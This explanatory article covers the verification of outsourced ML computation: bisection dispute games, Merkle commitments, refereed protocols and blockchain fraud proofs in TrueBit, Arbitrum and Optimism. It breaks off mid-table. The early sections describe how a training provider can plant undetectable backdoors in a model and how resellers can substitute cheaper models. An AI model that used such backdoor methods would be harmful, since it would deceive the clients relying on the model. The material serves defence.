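# Optimistic and Refereed Verification of Machine Learning Computation

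## Checking a computation that someone else has run

Training or running a large neural network takes hardware that most organisations do not own, so they pay other companies to do the work. Verification of machine learning computation is the study of how these clients can check that the company really did it. In one family of methods, based on disputes, several parties run the same computation, or stand ready to, and if two of them report different results, a referee with very little computing power works out who is wrong by redoing one small step. The idea comes from cryptography. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes a protocol in which a weak client hires several servers and gets the correct answer as long as one of them is honest. Blockchain developers took up the idea some years later, and researchers have been adapting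 it to neural networks since about 2021.

### What can go wrong

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of an education start-up that wants to fine-tune Llama-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, by continuing its training on the start-up's own teaching material. The start-up lacks the machines, so it pays a provider to do the training and gets back a file of 70 billion numbers. It cannot tell from the file how the provider produced them. The provider may have stopped training early to save money, added misleading examples to the data, or planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour on inputs of the attacker's choosing. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adds some less obvious shortcuts: skipping batches of data, reusing out-of-date corrections to the parameters,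 and calculating at a lower numerical precision than the contract specifies.

A client who only wants to run a finished model faces different risks. The provider can swap in a cheaper model, such as the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 instead of the 405-billion-parameter version, or a quantized copy, which stores its weights in fewer bits and so needs less memory. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a provider may do this just to move traffic off a busy server. Even then, the client does not get the model it paid for. The provider can also stop the calculation before the last layers of the network, which is known as early exit.

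There is some evidence that substitution happens. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers of well-known models, and 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares an endpoint's answers with those of known models. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues stress that a fingerprint match is only probabilistic. It also does not show that the operator meant to deceive anyone. Unofficial resellers are an unusually opaque part of the market, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a large cloud company would do the same.

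Testing a provider's outputs can catch some kinds of cheating. Text classifiers can tell different models apart quite well, but Cai and colleagues found that they did no better than chance at telling a model's output from that of its quantized copy. A provider can also evade tests by sending only some requests to the cheaper model, or by recognising common benchmark questions and answering those with the promised model. Statistical tests are improving, and *API-TAIL* (2026) describes one that detects low rates of substitution with few queries. Such tests give evidence about a provider's conduct over a batch of answers, but they cannot certify that a particular answer is right.

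For training, the case against relying on tests is stronger because part of it has been proved. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier. The provider returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which it uses to sell applicants changes to a few digits of the requested amount that make the model approve the loan. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a bank that can only query the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from a model without the backdoor. For certain simple learning methods, the bank cannot detect the backdoor even with the full weights and the training data. In those cases, the provider runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

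So the client has to check the process as well as the result, fix the random numbers, and be able to write the process down. Goldwasser and colleagues note that verified delegation suits a provider who supplies only computing power. It is much harder to apply when the client is paying for expertise and cannot specify the right procedure in advance.

### Ways to check, and how much honesty each one needs

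The client has roughly five options.

- It can repeat the whole computation, which defeats the purpose of paying someone else.
- It can give the job to several providers and accept the majority's answer.
- It can insist on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that signs a statement of what it ran, and then it has to trust the chip's maker and the seal.
- It can demand a cryptographic proof of correctness, which requires no second party but typically costs at least a thousand times as much to produce as the computation itself, according to Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*.
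- It can let parties who disagree argue the matter out before a weak referee.

A referee can identify the correct output if just one provider is honest, whereas in a majority vote, three colluding providers out of five will beat two honest ones. Suppose two providers are given the same program and input but report different outputs. There must be a first step at which both begin from the same intermediate result and end with different ones. The referee carries out that step and sees whose result is wrong. An honest provider has done every step correctly, so it wins each such comparison however many opponents it faces. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) states that if any number of providers give *k* different answers and one provider is honest, the referee accepts the honest answer and rejects the other *k* − 1.

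As a rough calculation, suppose each of five providers is honest with probability one half, independently of the others, and the dishonest ones all give the same wrong answer. A majority vote is then right half the time, while the probability that at least one provider is honest, which is what refereeing requires, is 31/32, or about 97%. The weak point is the independence assumption, since providers may collude, or may rent space in the same data centre and suffer the same fault. If no provider is honest, the referee still accepts an answer, and the client has no sign that it is wrong.

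### States, operators and training steps

The argument above assumed that a computation has definite steps and that honest parties always agree about them. Conway, So and colleagues (2024), in *opML*, make this precise. A state is everything the machine holds at one moment. The run is a sequence of states *S*₀, *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ, in which the program and its input fix *S*₀, and a known function produces each later state from the one before:

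*S*ᵢ = *VM*(*S*ᵢ₋₁)

If a program doubles a number, adds one, and doubles again, a correct run starting from 3 goes 3, 6, 7, 14. A faulty run might go 3, 6, 8, 16. The outputs differ, but the last step of the faulty run is correct, since 8 doubled is 16. The error is in the second step, so a referee who checked only the last step would miss it.

The function has to be deterministic, so that the same state always leads to the same next state. Programs that use random numbers can meet this condition if the parties agree beforehand on the seed, the starting value from which a computer generates those numbers. Rounding is a harder problem, because different chips may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different sums, so two honest parties can get different results.

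A neural network divides naturally into steps. At the finest level, each neuron multiplies the values *a*ᵢ from earlier neurons by weights *w*ᵢⱼ, adds the products and applies a fixed function φ, giving *a*ⱼ = φ(Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ*a*ᵢ). In practice the software handles whole arrays of numbers, called tensors, at once. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) calls one tensor-level function, such as a matrix multiplication, an operator, and describes the network as a graph with operators as nodes and arrows for the data that passes between them. The graph has no loops, so the parties can agree on an order in which each operator comes after those it depends on. This order gives a definite meaning to "the first operator where the two runs differ".

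Training repeats a cycle, called a training step, many times. The forward pass runs a batch of examples through the graph to compute predictions and a loss, which measures how bad the predictions are. The backward pass works through the graph in reverse to compute the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change as each weight increases. The optimizer then updates the weights. The simplest rule is *w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − η*g*ₜ, where *g*ₜ is the gradient and η sets the size of the update. Adam, a common optimizer, also stores two running averages for every weight, which together take up twice as much memory as the weights.

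Arun and colleagues therefore define the state of a training run as the weights together with the optimizer's memory, and treat each training step as a move from one state to the next. Each step is a graph of operators, which now includes those of the backward pass and the update. A dispute can narrow first to one training step and then to one operator inside it.

All this assumes that the client has fully specified the job. In Su and colleagues' scheme, the client publishes the starting weights, the dataset, the number of steps, the update rule, the order of the batches, the source of randomness and the numerical settings before the provider begins. If the client leaves one of these open, two honest providers may choose differently, and a dishonest one can pass off cheating as a legitimate choice.

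### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

The state of a large model takes up many gigabytes, too much for a weak referee to receive and compare at every step. The referee can compare hashes instead. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. The same data always gives the same hash, and finding two different inputs with the same hash should be infeasible. Publishing the hash of a state therefore commits a provider to that state. If the provider later reveals the data, anyone can check it against the hash, so the provider cannot substitute other data without being detected.

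A single hash has one drawback: checking even a small piece of the data requires all of it. A Merkle tree removes the drawback by hashing in layers. The IETF, the body that maintains the internet's technical standards, defines such a tree in RFC 9162 (2021), a specification for public logs of website certificates. Here is a tree of that kind over four saved checkpoints of a training run, *C*₀ to *C*₃:

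```
          root
         /    \
        g      h
       / \    / \
      a   b  c   d
      |   |  |   |
     C0  C1  C2  C3
```

The provider hashes each checkpoint with a 0 in front to get the leaves *a* = *H*(0, *C*₀), and likewise *b*, *c* and *d*. It then hashes the leaves in pairs with a 1 in front to get *g* = *H*(1, *a*, *b*) and *h* = *H*(1, *c*, *d*), and hashes those the same way to get root = *H*(1, *g*, *h*). The leading 0 or 1 stops anyone from passing off an inner node as a leaf. The provider publishes only the root.

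Suppose the referee wants to see *C*₂. The provider sends *C*₂ and two hashes, *d* and *g*. The referee doesn't need the other three checkpoints. It computes *c* from *C*₂, then *h* from *c* and *d*, then the root from *g* and *h*, and compares this root with the published one. If the provider altered *C*₂, *c* comes out different, and so do *h* and the root.

Doubling the number of leaves adds only one hash to the proof, so the saving grows quickly with size. Conway and colleagues put a machine's whole memory into a tree with 27 levels and leaves of 32 bytes, which covers 4 gigabytes. Linking any one leaf to the root takes 27 hashes, which is less than a kilobyte. Srivastava and colleagues instead use checkpoints of the weights as leaves, as in the example, and Verde uses the operators of a training step. In every case the tree shows only that an item belongs to what the provider committed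 to. The provider can still commit to a wrong result, but it cannot change that result during a dispute.

### Who computes, and when

Two arrangements use these tools. In refereed delegation, the client gives the job to at least two providers from the start and compares their answers. If the answers match, the client accepts immediately. If they differ, the providers take the dispute to the referee. The drawback is that the computation always runs at least twice, even when there is no dispute.

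In optimistic verification, a single provider runs the job and the result stands unless someone objects. In *Game of Coding* (2026), some nodes compute and others, the challengers, monitor what they submit. In TAO, the provider posts a single commitment to the model's weights, graph, input and output, which starts a challenge window of fixed length. If nobody objects before the window closes, a coordinator releases the client's payment and the result is final. If somebody objects, the coordinator freezes the provider's bond, a deposit made in advance, and the dispute game begins. A provider that loses forfeits the bond. In opML, the challenger must also put down a deposit. The coordinator can be a program on a blockchain or a company that both sides trust.

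When nobody checks the result, optimistic verification takes little more computation than a single run, but the client has to wait for the challenge window to close. The guarantee that one honest party is enough also depends on someone deciding to redo the work and finishing in time, whereas in refereed delegation the client has already hired a second party to do it. If nobody challenges a result, it may be correct, or nobody may have checked it.

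Some schemes fall between these two approaches or depart from them. Srivastava and colleagues have the client call in an auditor to repeat the training once the model starts to behave suspiciously. This may catch a poor model from a lazy provider, but a well-made backdoor raises no suspicion until someone uses it. Su and colleagues instead have a committee replay randomly chosen parts of the training run after the provider has committed to all of it. This adds only 14.3% to the computation needed for unverified training. However, the committee needs an honest majority, so the scheme loses the main advantage of resolving disputes over taking a vote.

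The literature uses the terms "optimistic" and "refereed" loosely. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) classifies Verde as optimistic delegation, alongside opML and TAO, although Verde's client hires several providers every time. The grouping makes some sense because, once two parties disagree, the referee in both arrangements must find the first step on which they differ without redoing the rest.

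## How bisection finds the first disputed step

Bisection finds the disputed step in a billion-step computation with about thirty questions to each party. If the referee instead asked both parties for the hash of every state and compared the two lists, it would have to read two billion hashes. Canetti and colleagues built their 2011 protocol on bisection and describe it for a Turing machine, the simple abstract computer of complexity theory. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) restates it for a machine with ordinary memory and instructions.

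### The protocol step by step

The parties and the referee first agree on the program and its input, which determine the starting state *S*₀ and its hash. They also fix a maximum number of steps, *n*. If the program stops early, the machine repeats its last state until step *n*, so every run has the same length. A dispute between two parties, A and B, then goes as follows.

1. Each party runs the program and sends the referee the hash of its final state. If the two hashes match, the referee accepts the result and there is no dispute.
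2. If they differ, the referee asks both parties for the hash of the state halfway through.
3. If the halfway hashes match, the referee keeps the second half of the run. If they differ, it keeps the first half.
4. The referee goes on halving until only two neighbouring states remain, *S*ₘ and *S*ₘ₊₁. The parties give the same hash for *S*ₘ and different hashes for *S*ₘ₊₁.
5. The referee asks A for the data needed to carry out that one step, and carries it out. If the result has the hash that A claimed, A wins. Otherwise B wins.

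A can send only part of the state in item 5, because one machine instruction reads and writes only a few words of memory. The hash of a state is the root of a Merkle tree over the machine's memory. For each word that the instruction reads or writes, A sends the address, the value and the neighbouring hashes that link the value to the root, and the referee checks the value against the hash both parties accepted for *S*ₘ. When the instruction writes a new value, the referee replaces the old one and uses the same neighbouring hashes to recompute the root, so it can hash the updated memory without ever holding all of it.

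### Why an honest party always wins

Let *h*ᵢ be the hash that an honest party gives for state *i*, and *d*ᵢ the hash that its opponent gives. The program and input fix the starting state, so *h*₀ = *d*₀. The final hashes differ, *h*ₙ ≠ *d*ₙ, since otherwise there would be nothing to dispute. The hashes must therefore change from equal to unequal somewhere in between, so there is at least one *m* with *h*ₘ = *d*ₘ and *h*ₘ₊₁ ≠ *d*ₘ₊₁. Bisection always finds such an *m*, because after every halving the referee keeps a stretch with equal hashes at its left end and unequal hashes at its right end.

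The honest party can answer every question truthfully because each one concerns a state it has computed or can recompute. At the disputed step, its state *S*ₘ is correct, and the opponent has given the same hash for it. Only one state can follow *S*ₘ, so a referee who carries out the step gets *h*ₘ₊₁. If the referee asks the honest party for the data, the result matches its claim. If the referee asks the opponent, the opponent loses because no valid data lead from *h*ₘ to *d*ₘ₊₁.

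This holds whatever the opponent answers, even if it answers at random or copies the honest party for a while, because each answer only determines which half the referee searches next.

The step that bisection finds need not be the first one on which the parties differ. A dishonest party could give a false hash for state 10, a true one for state 20 and a false one for state 30, and the search might end between 20 and 30. The honest party still wins, because the proof requires only a step where the parties agree on the starting state but not on the resulting state.

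### What the proof needs

Besides the agreed starting state, the proof requires a deterministic computation, a binding hash, answers that arrive in time and at least one honest party. The earlier example, a program that doubles a number, adds one and doubles again (3, 6, 7, 14 when run correctly), can show what goes wrong when each of these is missing.

An honest party may lose if the computation is not deterministic. Suppose one honest party's machine doubles 3 and gets 6, while another's gets 6.0001 because it rounds differently. Their final hashes differ, and the search leads to the first doubling, where the referee's machine can agree with at most one of them. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) describes the existing protocols as suited to fully specified, deterministic computations whose input the referee can read in full.

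If the hash is not binding, a dishonest party may find another number, say 9, with the same hash as 6. Both parties give this hash for the state after the first step. When the referee asks for the state itself, the dishonest party supplies 9. The referee adds one and gets 10, which matches the party's false claim. *Specular* (2022) therefore calls the protocol computationally sound, meaning it is secure only against opponents who lack the computing power to find two values with the same hash.

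Without a deadline, a party that is about to lose can stop answering and leave the dispute open forever. Nehab and Teixeira eliminate any party that misses its deadline. This rule also eliminates an honest party whose connection fails for long enough, so the deadline has to exceed the longest delay an honest party could suffer.

### When every party is dishonest

If all the parties report the same wrong answer, the referee accepts it immediately. If they report different wrong answers, the referee holds a dispute and one of them wins. Suppose A claims the run 3, 6, 8, 16 and B claims 3, 6, 7, 15. They agree on 6 and disagree on the next state, so the referee adds one to 6, gets 7, and rules for B. It then accepts B's answer of 15, although the correct answer is 14, because it never checks the last step, where B cheated.

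The parties can also agree on a false intermediate state. The referee will then treat it as correct, because it compares their hashes only with each other and has no true value to check them against.

As long as the other three conditions hold, any party that loses has still made at least one false claim or missed a deadline, so the referee never convicts an honest party. The winner, however, may also be dishonest. A stricter referee could ask both parties for the data behind the disputed step, and if both failed, that would show that neither was honest. But dishonest parties who work together can easily avoid this by having one of them do that step correctly.

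### A computation of a million steps

Suppose that in a run of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 steps, the parties have the same states up to number 700,000 and different ones from number 700,001 onwards.

| Round | Disputed stretch | State the referee asks about | Hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1,048,576 | 524,288 | same |
| 2 | 524,288 to 1,048,576 | 786,432 | different |
| 3 | 524,288 to 786,432 | 655,360 | same |
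| 4 | 655,360 to 786,432 | 720,896 | different |
| 5 | 655,360 to 720,896 | 688,128 | same |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 700,000 to 700,002 | 700,001 | different |

In each round the referee sends two questions and gets two hashes back, which makes 80 messages over 20 rounds. The two final hashes sent at the start, and the request and reply for the disputed step at the end, bring the total to 84. The 42 hashes take up 1,344 bytes.

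In the last step, if the memory is 4 gigabytes in a tree of 27 levels, as in opML, each word that the instruction reads or writes comes with 27 hashes and a 32-byte leaf, or 896 bytes. An instruction that reads three words and writes one needs about 3.6 kilobytes of data. The referee computes 28 hashes for each read and 56 for the write, or 140 in all. In total, it settles the dispute with about 5 kilobytes of data and 140 hashes, and executes one instruction instead of a million. A run a thousand times as long would need ten more rounds, but the last step would require the same amount of data and hashing.

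The parties do more work than the referee. Nehab and Teixeira have each party keep a copy of the state at the left end of the disputed stretch, so it can compute the next midpoint from there. Each party then recomputes at most half the run in the first round, a quarter in the second, and so on, for a total of at most one extra run. Each party also has to hash its state in every round. If a program is short but uses a lot of memory, hashing all of that memory 20 times can take longer than running the program.

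### Splitting into more parts

The referee can also divide the disputed stretch into *N* parts. Each party then sends *N* − 1 hashes per round, and the referee keeps the part that ends at the first hash on which they differ. The number of rounds falls from log₂ *n* to log₂ *n* / log₂ *N*, rounded up. For the million-step run:

| Parts per round | Rounds | Hashes from each party | Size of these hashes |
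|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 4 | 10 | 30 | 960 bytes |
| 32 | 4 | 124 | 4 kilobytes |
| 1,024 | 2 | 2,046 | 65 kilobytes |
| 1,048,576 | 1 | 1,048,575 | 34 megabytes |

If each party has an hour to reply, a dispute that splits the disputed steps into two parts each round can last 20 hours, and one that splits them into 32 can last four. With the wider split, the parties still recompute at most about one full run, but they have to hash 124 states instead of 20. The extra data are small, so a moderately wide split is usually worthwhile, especially when the referee is a blockchain contract and every round adds a wait.

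In Nehab and Teixeira's version, before the dispute starts, each party commits to its whole history by building a second Merkle tree, whose leaves are the state hashes of all the steps, and publishing the root. The referee then works down both trees together. At each level it asks each party for the two hashes below the current node and checks that they combine to give that node. If the left-hand hashes differ between the parties, it goes left, and otherwise it goes right. This leads to the first step on which the histories differ. *Proofs of Proof-of-Stake with Sublinear Complexity* (2022) uses the same descent for disputes between two provers, and a prover whose hashes fail the check loses at once.

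Hashing the state after every instruction would make the computation many times slower. Nehab and Teixeira therefore have the parties record a hash only every 2²⁴ steps (about 17 million), then hash at shorter intervals within the disputed stretch.

### Quin and later measurements

Canetti and colleagues also wrote a prototype called Quin, which applies the protocol to Windows programs for x86 processors, the kind in most PCs. Van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2014) explain in *VerSum* that Quin runs standard programs, so a client doesn't have to rewrite its software, and keeps a Merkle tree over the program's memory. However, even a slight change to the input means running the whole program again.

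Canetti and colleagues tested Quin on live cloud servers with several parameter settings. Their abstract calls the protocol practical and efficient for both the servers and the client, but gives no timings.

Nehab and Teixeira timed a later system on a program of about 10.2 billion instructions, which calculated electricity bills for 100 households under Linux. The program took 109 seconds on one processor core without the record of hashes and 250 seconds with it. Spreading the hashing over eight cores cut this to 163 seconds. A dispute between two sides took about eight minutes. These times are for a program running inside an emulator, which imitates a simple processor in software so that every computer produces exactly the same states.

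Storage can be a bigger burden than time. VerSum, a system for computing over large public records such as the Bitcoin blockchain, uses function calls and returns as its steps instead of machine instructions. To list the unspent transactions in 14 gigabytes of Bitcoin data, a VerSum server built about 365 gigabytes of hashed data structures. It could then answer 4,000 client queries a second.

### Refereed games and the one-round protocol

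Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz introduced the idea of a weak judge between two powerful opponents in 1988, and later authors call such contests refereed games. Gutoski and Watrous (2004), in *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, define such a game as a conversation between a verifier with limited computing power and two provers with unlimited power. One prover argues that the verifier should accept a given input, the other argues that the verifier should reject it, and neither sees the other's messages.

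Feige and Kilian worked out in 1997 how much such a verifier can decide. According to Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, one round of questions is enough for every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. With more rounds, the verifier can decide even problems that need exponential time. These results assume provers with unlimited computing power, but a cloud company needs a protocol in which the honest side does little more than the computation itself. According to Nehab and Teixeira, hash functions brought a further improvement by removing the need to keep each party's messages secret from the other. The proof above works even if the opponent hears everything.

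*Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), the journal version of the work by Canetti and colleagues, also contains a one-round protocol. The protocol builds on Feige and Kilian's methods and works for a restricted class of computations, log-space uniform NC circuits. A circuit is a network of logic gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. The depth of NC circuits grows very slowly with the size of the input, so they suit work that many processors can share. "Log-space uniform" means that a program with very little memory can generate the circuit's description.

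The methods behind the protocol turn logic into polynomials over a finite set of numbers. Two different polynomials of degree *D* in one variable can agree in at most *D* places. If the set has a million numbers and the degree is 10, a referee who picks a number at random will notice the difference with a probability of at least 99.999%. Even a server with unlimited computing power therefore has only a small chance of getting a wrong answer accepted, a property called statistical security. Bisection is weaker in this respect because it fails against anyone who can find two different states with the same hash.

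Kol and Raz independently found a similar one-round protocol and showed how extra rounds reduce communication. For a circuit of *s* gates and depth *d*, their protocol with *r* rounds exchanges about *d*^(1/*r*) bits, times a power of log *s*. With a single round, communication grows in proportion to the depth. This is a serious limit for training a neural network, because each training step has to wait for the one before, so the depth grows with the length of the run. Kol and Raz also assume that the provers cannot communicate with each other, which is hard to enforce between two companies. Bisection handles long chains of steps easily and needs no secrecy between the provers, so it is the better starting point for machine learning.

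### More than two parties

There are two original ways to extend bisection to more parties. Suppose ten parties, one of them honest, all report different results for the million-step run.

The referee can eliminate parties one or more at a time. It bisects with all ten at once until it finds a step that they all start in the same state but do not all finish in the same state. Each party sends its data for that step, and the referee eliminates every party whose claim fails. Only one result can be right, so at least one claim must fail, and the honest party's claim never does. The referee repeats this with the remaining parties until they all agree. In the worst case it eliminates one party at a time, which takes nine bisections and 180 rounds, and the honest party may have to recompute most of the run nine times.

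Alternatively, all pairs of parties that disagree can hold their disputes at the same time. All 45 disputes then finish within 20 rounds. The honest party loses none of them, so any other party that loses none must have reported the same result. But the honest party then has to defend its result in nine disputes at once, possibly over nine different parts of the run. Nehab and Teixeira point out that this soon exceeds what a participant's computer can handle.

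In both arrangements, the referee must eliminate the losing party without rejecting the answer it reported. A dishonest party can report the correct final hash and then lose on purpose by giving false intermediate hashes. If the referee also rejected that party's answer, it would reject the honest party's answer too. Every honest party must therefore defend its own claim, even when others have reported the same result.

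This also rules out a simple knockout tournament, in which parties with the same answer form a team and the honest party would face at most four opponents instead of nine. A dishonest party could join the honest party's team and then give a false intermediate hash partway through a dispute. Nehab and Teixeira fix this by forming teams only from parties that have committed to the same complete history, so no member can give a different intermediate hash later.

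## Fraud proofs on blockchains: TrueBit, Arbitrum and Optimism

Bisection needs a referee, and strangers may not have one they both trust. Blockchain developers used a smart contract as the referee. Smart contracts are small programs that run on Ethereum, a network of computers that keep one public ledger. A contract suits this role because anyone can follow the moves in a dispute, and the contract can rule against a party that misses a deadline, hold both parties' bonds, and pay them out according to the result.

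A blockchain that runs contracts is an extremely weak computer, because every machine in the network repeats each instruction. Users pay a fee, called gas, for this work. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) compares the whole network's capacity to that of a typical smartphone. The paper argues that higher fees would not solve the problem, because a machine that spends a long time checking other people's transactions falls behind those that skip the check. If enough machines skip it, wrong results get onto the ledger. The paper therefore treats the network as reliable only for very small computations.

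### TrueBit's verification game

Teutsch and Reitwießner designed TrueBit to let Ethereum contracts use the results of computations far too large to run on Ethereum. They credit the main idea to Canetti and colleagues, although they arrived at it independently. A client posts a program and a fee, and a lottery picks a provider from those who have put down a deposit. The provider runs the program and posts its answer, which anyone else with a deposit can challenge. The provider and challenger then play a verification game.

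1. The provider divides the disputed stretch of the run into *c* equal parts and posts *c* Merkle roots, one for the machine's state at the end of each part.
2. The challenger replies with a number *i*, the position of the first root that differs from its own.
3. The contract checks only that there are *c* roots and that *i* lies between 1 and *c*. A party that breaks these rules or misses a deadline loses.
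4. The parties repeat this on part *i* alone, until a single step remains.
5. The provider posts the few pieces of the state that this step involves, before and after, with the hashes that link them to the roots. The contract carries out the step and rules.

The challenger never posts a hash, which saves about half the data. A false *i* cannot defeat an honest provider, for the same reason that false hashes cannot in ordinary bisection.

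Teutsch and Reitwießner also describe a shorter game for matrix multiplication, which is most of the computation in a neural network. Each entry of the product is a sum of *n* terms, *c*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *a*ᵢₖ*b*ₖⱼ. The challenger names an entry it disputes and posts the running totals of the sum, *d*₀ to *d*ₙ. The contract checks that the totals start at 0 and do not end at the provider's value. The provider must then name a *k* for which *d*ₖ ≠ *d*ₖ₋₁ + *a*ᵢₖ*b*ₖⱼ, and the contract checks only that step.

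The sum 1×4 + 2×5 + 3×6, for example, has running totals 0, 4, 14 and 32. If the provider claimed 31, the challenger posts these totals and the provider can find no error in them. If the provider correctly claimed 32, a dishonest challenger must post a list that ends in a different number, such as 0, 4, 14, 33, and the provider points to the last step, where 14 + 18 does not equal 33. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, but the challenger posts only 4,097 totals for the disputed entry and the contract does one multiplication.

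A provider that loses forfeits its deposit, and a challenger that loses pays for the false alarm. The deposits must be large enough to cover the cost of the game, including the contract's work. Teutsch and Reitwießner did not believe anyone would check results purely out of honesty, so TrueBit sometimes makes providers submit wrong answers on purpose and offers a prize for finding them. They also warn that the game adds a lot of work for both parties, so a dispute may be impractical even when the original task is practical.

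### Programs that a contract can check

Dispute games are used mainly in optimistic rollups, which are cheaper blockchains that publish their transactions on Ethereum but carry them out on their own computers. Every hour or so, someone posts a claim on Ethereum about the rollup's new state. If nobody disputes it within the challenge window, users can rely on it to withdraw their money. A false claim could let a thief withdraw other people's deposits. Arbitrum One, one of the largest rollups, held about $3.4 billion in deposits in October 2024, according to Arbitrum.

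An ordinary program turns a list of transactions into a new state, but it is far too big for a contract to run. Arbitrum compiles this program in two ways. Validators, the computers that check the rollup, normally run a fast version. For disputes, Arbitrum compiles the program to WebAssembly (WASM), a simple instruction set originally made for web browsers, and then converts it to its own variant, WAVM. A contract on Ethereum can execute any single WAVM instruction. For this, a party supplies a one-step proof, which contains the data for that instruction and the hashes that tie the data to the agreed state.

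The contract also needs to identify the program the parties agreed to run. Arbitrum uses a hash called the WASM module root. According to L2BEAT, a group that monitors rollups, each claim records the root in force at posting, so a later upgrade does not change how the contract checks an earlier claim.

Optimism, the other large project, uses a virtual machine called Cannon, which imitates a 64-bit MIPS processor. MIPS is an instruction set for real chips. *Specular* explains that rollups choose small instruction sets of this kind because they keep the proof simple and because compilers can translate ordinary programming languages into them. Optimism lists what a party may have to give the contract for one instruction:

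- 188 bytes that describe the machine as a whole, including the Merkle root of its memory and the number of steps so far.
- 298 bytes for the active thread, the strand of the program that is running at that moment. They include its 32 registers and the address of its next instruction.
- One or more memory proofs, each made up of 32 bytes of memory and the 59 hashes that link them to the root, or 1,920 bytes in all.
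- Any outside data that the instruction reads, such as part of a transaction, which a party has to place in a separate contract beforehand.

The first memory proof covers the instruction, because the program sits in the same memory as its data. This stops a party from substituting a different instruction. An instruction that loads a number from memory needs a second proof. A 32-byte hash for the other threads brings the total to about 4.4 kilobytes.

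Cannon also removes the usual sources of variation between runs. When a program requests the time or random bytes, the machine calculates them from the step count. Only one thread runs at a time, and the machine forces a switch after 100,000 steps. All honest parties therefore get the same state after every instruction.

Each project has to build its machine twice, once as a contract and once as software that the parties run on their own computers. If the two versions execute even one instruction differently, the contract can rule against an honest party. Arbitrum warns that the contract could not detect some of these errors and that they could cause a security failure. The proof that an honest party always wins does not cover such errors, because it assumes that the referee executes the step correctly.

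### Blocks, big steps and small steps

Hashing the machine's state after every instruction would be too slow. In Cannon, writing one number to memory changes 59 hashes on the path to the root of the hash tree, and each takes far longer to compute than the write. A party that hashes the state only once every few million instructions can update the tree once for all the writes since the previous hash.

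The problem is worse in Arbitrum's current protocol because each party must commit to its whole history in advance, as in Nehab and Teixeira's tournaments. Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues (2024) designed this protocol in *BoLD*, mainly to stop attackers from dragging out disputes. One Arbitrum block can take up to 2⁴² instructions, or about 4.4 trillion. Arbitrum's current technical guide, also called *BoLD*, says the hashes for such a history would fill 4.35 terabytes, but this looks too low, since 2⁴² hashes of 32 bytes would fill about 141 terabytes. Either amount is impractical, so the parties search at three levels.

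| Level | What the parties compare | Largest number of items | Halvings | New bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | blocks between two claims | 2²⁶ | 26 | none |
| Big step | stretches of 2²³ instructions within one block | 2¹⁹ | 19 | 555 ETH |
| Small step | single instructions within one big step | 2²³ | 23 | 79 ETH |

At the first level, the parties compare block hashes, which they already have. They then rerun the first block on which they differ in the slow version of the program, recording a hash every 2²³ (about 8.4 million) instructions. Comparing these hashes narrows the dispute to one stretch of 2²³ instructions, and the parties hash after every instruction only within that stretch. Each party computes at most about 9 million hashes of the machine's state, and the search takes up to 68 halvings. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* reports that the most demanding part took about two and a half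 hours in tests on a rented server and cost about $2.50.

A hash at the end of a big step does not commit anyone to the states inside it, so an attacker could make many conflicting claims about them. A party therefore has to post a new bond in ETH, Ethereum's currency, each time the dispute moves down a level.

Optimism's game also changes scale partway through, with the parties first comparing states of the rollup and then searching the MIPS run. According to L2BEAT's *OP Mainnet*, the game has up to 73 levels and makes this switch at level 30. The parties post one hash per move instead of committing to a whole history.

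### Why the challenge window is about a week

Alvarez and colleagues estimate that an honest party needs only several hours to make all its moves. The rest of the window protects against censorship, in which an attacker keeps other people's messages off Ethereum while its own get through. If *C*ₘₐₓ is the longest total time for which an attacker could do this, and *D* is the time an honest party needs for its moves, then

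challenge period ≥ *C*ₘₐₓ + *D*

They put *C*ₘₐₓ at about a week, which they call conservative. The figure is a judgement about how quickly people would react. Arbitrum credits it to Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, and explains it as the longest an attacker could hold up the network before its community stepped in. TrueBit's designers had assumed that nobody would censor individual transactions, because the miners who then ran Ethereum could not easily tell what a transaction would do.

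Arbitrum's first protocol, which went live in 2020, gave each party a chess clock with one challenge period on it that ran only during that party's turn. A dispute could last two periods, since a dishonest party could let its own clock run out and censor the honest party for most of the other period. The current protocol attaches the timers to claims instead of parties, but the limit is still two periods.

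These figures don't include time to redo the computation, because validators follow the rollup continuously and already know the right answer. A challenger that has to repeat a three-week training run on similar hardware needs three weeks before it can object. But if the referee is a company that both sides trust to receive their messages, the window needs little extra time to allow for censorship.

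### The two systems in late 2026

At first, Arbitrum let only a fixed list of well-known parties take part in disputes. Its current protocol is open to anyone who can afford the bonds. Optimism opened proposals and challenges to everyone on its main network, OP Mainnet, on 10 June 2024. The terms below come from both projects' documentation and from L2BEAT's *Arbitrum One* and its page on OP Mainnet, which includes an upgrade of 24 September 2026.

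| | Arbitrum One | OP Mainnet |
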